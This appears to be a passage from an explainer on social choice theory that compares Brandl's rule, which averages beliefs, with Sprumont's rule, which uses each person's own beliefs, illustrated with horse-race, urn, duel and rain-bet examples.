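The difference between adding utilities and averaging beliefs is smaller than it looks. Dividing total utility by the number of people doesn't change the ranking of acts. If we added people's probabilities, the probabilities of all the states would sum to the number of people, so we divide by that number only to make them sum to 1, as they must in a belief.

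Beliefs already have a common scale, because each person's probabilities add up to 1. Utilities have no such total, so Brandl's rule scales each person's utilities to have a range of 1.

But beliefs can be mistaken in a way that tastes can't, and an equal say is harder to defend when one person knows more than another. If Ann is a meteorologist, averaging her forecast with Ben's guess makes society's belief less accurate. Anonymity excludes Ann's expertise from consideration because the profile contains only preferences.

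Averaging beliefs can also fail when people are equally well informed but know different things. In an example from Brandl, Ann and Ben start out thinking that each of three horses is equally likely to win a race. Ann then privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and Ben learns that horse 2 can't. Each now thinks horse 3 has a 50% chance of winning, so the average is also 50%. Society is therefore indifferent between a bet that horse 3 will win and a bet that horse 1 or horse 2 will, although Ann's and Ben's information together implies that horse 3 will win.

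A geometric mean, which multiplies people's probabilities and takes a root, would solve this problem. Horses 1 and 2 each get a probability of zero from someone, so only horse 3 is left. But every kind of mean fails in an example of Mongin's. Ann and Ben each secretly draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn in which, say, 1% of the balls are white. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Each has drawn a white ball, so the number is even only if the other's ball is white too, and both answer 1%. Any mean of 1% and 1% is 1%. But the observer can infer from their answers that both balls are white, so the number is certainly even.

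If Ann and Ben can talk and have no reason to deceive each other, they can pool what they know before anyone averages their probabilities. The 2024 paper *Bayesian Social Aggregation* argues that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition of Gilboa and colleagues already knows enough to pool their private information. Averaging is therefore most plausible for disagreements that remain after people have shared their evidence.

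### Keeping each person's own probabilities

Sprumont's 2019 rule adds up people's normalised expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own belief. It satisfies the full Pareto condition, since anything that raises someone's expected utility and lowers nobody's also raises the total. As Brandl explains, Sprumont's axioms include this condition and a requirement that beliefs don't affect the ranking of outcomes that are certain. Under another axiom, the ranking of acts stays the same when we add an outcome that doesn't change anyone's best or worst outcome.

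Sprumont doesn't require society to have a single belief. Under his rule, society would rather give Ann a ticket if it rains than if it stays dry, but would rather give Ben one if it stays dry. This violates Savage's axioms, under which the prize shouldn't affect which event one prefers to bet on. Society's preferences still satisfy another of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same outcome don't affect how the acts compare.

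The table shows the totals under both rules for the duel and for two ways of giving Ann a ticket.

| | Sprumont: own beliefs | Brandl: average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Fight the duel | 1.7 | 1 |
| Don't fight | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ticket for Ann if it rains | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 80% chance of a ticket for Ann from the wheel | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Sprumont's rule favours the duel, as it would whenever each man put his chance of winning above 70%. Brandl's rule rejects it however confident they are. Both rules would favour fighting if not fighting had a utility of only 0.4, because each man would then accept an even chance of death.

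In the ticket example, Brandl's rule is the one that looks bad. Ann would rather bet on rain than take the 80% chance, and nobody else minds, but society overrules her because Ben disagrees with her about how likely rain is.

Sprumont's rule also needs a set of relevant outcomes, chosen outside the theory, to determine each person's best and worst. *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont 2018) gives an example in which Ann and Ben have different diseases. Each disease may have no treatment, a good one or an excellent one, worth 0, ½ and 1 to the patient. A good treatment for Ann alone ties with a good treatment for Ben alone. But if an excellent treatment for Ben's disease turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes his best relevant outcome and scores 1, so society prefers it to a good treatment for Ann. Brandl's scores also depend on the set of outcomes, but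 he keeps that set fixed.

Sprumont defends the full Pareto condition by questioning whether the probabilities in Savage's theory are opinions about what will happen. He cites an example that Savage discussed with the economist Robert Aumann, about a man whose wife is gravely ill. Suppose the man thinks she has an 80% chance of dying, and a prize would be worth 10 to him if she lives but only 1 if she dies. A bet on her survival is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to him, and a bet on her death is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. He bets like someone who gives her death a probability of 0.8/2.8, or about 29%. If society averaged that 29% with other people's forecasts, the result would partly reflect how little he would value the prize after her death, not just how likely he thinks she is to die. Brandl accepts that his axioms make sense only if people's utilities don't depend on the state in this way.

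A compromise would be to respect only those unanimous preferences that everyone would still have under some single shared belief. Brandl describes a condition of this kind, which Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed in 2014. The duel fails this test, because no probability gives both men more than a 70% chance of winning. Ann's bet on rain passes, because it is better for her if rain is 90% likely and makes no difference to Ben. But Ben's corresponding bet also passes, and accepting both brings back the contradiction about the chance of rain. A society that wants to stop the duel and also let Ann and Ben bet their own tickets on the weather therefore can't have a single belief.
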